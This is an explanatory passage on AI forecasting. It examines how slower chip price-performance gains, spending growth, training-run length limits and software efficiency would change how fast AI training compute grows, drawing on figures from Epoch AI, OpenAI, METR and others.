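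Large training jobs also need spare machines. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four tested machines on standby, which adds 0.4% to the number of machines. Replacing failed machines with these spares is about 11 times as fast as sending the whole job back to the queue.

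## What slower hardware gains would do to AI forecasts

If chip performance per dollar grew 20% a year instead of 49%, a thousandfold increase in the compute used to train a model would take about eight months longer, provided developers kept raising their spending as fast as they do now. If spending stopped growing, the same slowdown would add about 21 years. How much hardware trends matter for AI forecasts therefore depends mostly on how long spending can keep growing rapidly, and on whether better software can make up for slower hardware gains.

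### Breaking down training compute

Forecasters split the compute behind a training run into three factors:

training compute = spending × peak computation per dollar × share of peak achieved

Spending here means the cost of the chip time the run uses, so it rises when a developer uses more chips or runs them for longer. The equation is true by definition, and the growth factors multiply. At Epoch AI's growth rates of 5-fold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold for performance per dollar, spending and the share of peak speed achieved must together grow by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, a year. Epoch AI's range of 4-fold to 6-fold for training compute puts that factor between 2.7 and 4.0. Nearly all of this growth has to come from spending, because well-run training jobs already reach 40% to 55% of peak speed and can't go above 100%.

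If price-performance grows by a factor h each year and the other factors together grow by a factor r, a thousandfold increase takes

years = ln 1000 / (ln h + ln r)

| Yearly growth in the other factors | Price-performance +49% a year | Price-performance +20% a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (present rate) | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 2-fold | 6.3 years | 7.9 years | 1.6 years |
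| 1.14-fold | 13 years | 22 years | 9 years |
| None | 17 years | 38 years | 21 years |

The third row uses the growth that analysts' estimates imply for the big cloud companies' capital spending after 2026. Hardware now accounts for only a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, so losing more than half of that quarter makes little difference. The loss would matter much more if budgets were flat, because hardware would then account for all of the growth.

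At the 40% growth measured for 8-bit arithmetic, a developer with a flat budget would need 20.5 years instead of 17.

### What earlier forecasts assumed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report made a forecast that was close for hardware but much too low for spending. It assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, which is 32% growth a year, somewhat below the 40% to 49% that buyers of AI chips have seen since 2023. It also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years. Together these assumptions imply that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year after 2025, while Epoch AI's trend is fivefold a year. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, but recent estimates of that progress are much faster.

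Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps. Two of these steps depend heavily on hardware. They gave a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent, and a 46% chance that industry can build enough chips and power plants. A reader who raised both to 100% would still get only 5.4% from the other eight steps.

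In the cost step, uncertainty about hardware growth matters less than uncertainty about how much computing a human-level system needs. Over 15 years, hardware would improve 400-fold at 49% growth a year and 15-fold at 20%, a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a ceiling of 100-fold, which lies between the two. They estimate from the human brain that AGI needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude in each direction.

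That brain-based estimate now looks high for work done on a computer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the brain estimate, that capacity could have run the equivalent of only 2 to 17 people. Yet according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Doing nearly all valuable work is much harder, since it includes physical jobs.

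The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was also moderate on hardware. It projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them, and that the leading companies' capacity would grow about 3.4-fold. Both figures were somewhat low for the first year, when the world's capacity roughly tripled and OpenAI's grew about fourfold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi judges that AI is speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

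### Limits that could slow compute growth

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but they can't get much longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

A simple model shows why such a limit exists. A developer who waits can start with better chips, better software and a bigger budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must finish by a fixed date achieves progress proportional to

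L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. A nine-month limit corresponds to a g of 1.33, or 3.8-fold improvement a year. If price-performance growth fell from 49% to 20%, g would fall to 1.12 and the best length would rise to almost 11 months. Slower hardware progress would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would offset a little of the loss.

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4), unless developers added chips faster. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years. That is a longer delay than slower hardware progress would cause if spending kept growing at its present rate. Adding chips faster may be difficult, because training runs can outgrow the world's stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used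 for frontier training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, barely faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold.

The largest developers still have room to increase their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 for training, research and serving users. If their share started at 20% and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

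After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to raise capital spending about 2.7-fold a year if price-performance grew 49% a year, or 3.3-fold if it grew 20%. Even doubling spending each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the economy dramatically. If spending grows more slowly, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies can keep training new models with the compute they have.

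Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build a computing cluster and finishing it. It starts from OpenAI's compute stock, worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The estimate covers a company's whole stock, so a single training run could keep growing faster for a while by using a larger share of it.

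OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. However, companies order data centres years ahead, so much of that spending reflects earlier decisions.

### Software as a substitute for hardware

Forecasters account for better methods by multiplying training compute by software efficiency. The result, called effective compute, is how much compute older methods would have needed for the same performance.

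In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured efficiency by the price of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They fitted the logarithm of the price against the date and the model's score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

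Cheaper chips and fiercer competition account for part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of those models can't charge much more than the computing costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

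Rates varied widely around the average. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming test had just 21 price points. But the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and generated more text before answering.

Estimates for training are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. It also lists a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of published estimates, gives a several-fold yearly reduction for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

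Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, who compete to train the same small language model in the least time on standard hardware, have achieved even faster gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. That is a 33-fold speedup without better chips, though methods that work on a small model may help less on a large one.

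Recent commercial models also show that a model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI got large returns by expanding reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage had used only a small part of the total training compute, so the company could scale it up without adding much to the total.

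In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and if training compute had grown fivefold a year from there, the largest runs of 2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A forecast based only on training compute would have badly misjudged these Claude models.

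### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on part of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.156 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% more probability on average.

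Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the decline should slow down. Either the methods improved unusually fast or OpenAI increased pretraining compute in a burst.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. In that case, the fast decline in loss would be catching up and should not continue at the same rate. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. He also reports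 doubts about whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Loss is an incomplete measure of capability in any case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index:

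| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break of early 2026 also does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from generating longer answers. The loss data therefore show that pretraining can improve much faster than its earlier trend, but they are weak evidence that software alone can replace hardware.

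### Whether better software needs more compute

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If computing power stopped growing, software progress might slow down too. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take with flat spending under three assumptions about software:

| Software progress | Price-performance +49% a year | Price-performance +20% a year |
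|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 38 years |
| 3-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |
| In proportion to growth in compute | 10 years | 23 years |

The last row assumes that 5-fold growth in compute has produced 3-fold growth in software efficiency, and that the two will keep growing in the same ratio on a logarithmic scale. Slower hardware gains add less than a year to the wait if software progress is independent of compute, even with flat budgets, but they more than double the wait if software progress depends on compute.

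Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 study *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the second view. It forecasts the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the study's model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so task length grows in proportion to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth, the study found that agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model assumes that AI will not improve its own software fast enough to make up for scarce chips.

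Some evidence suggests that compute isn't yet limiting software progress. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. According to Zvi's summary, METR found no bottlenecks so far, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so we can't infer from this evidence what would happen if compute stopped growing.

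OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked how much of the team's staff they would give up, the median was 40%. The compute answer suggests that teams with good agents could manage with somewhat less compute, at least for a few months.

The agents also run on chips. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at customer prices in October 2026, enough to rent about 34 H100s around the clock at November's rate. For the tenth of researchers who used the most, the figure was at least $23,000. As agents take over more of the research, a shortage of chips would limit how many agents can work as well as how many experiments can be run.
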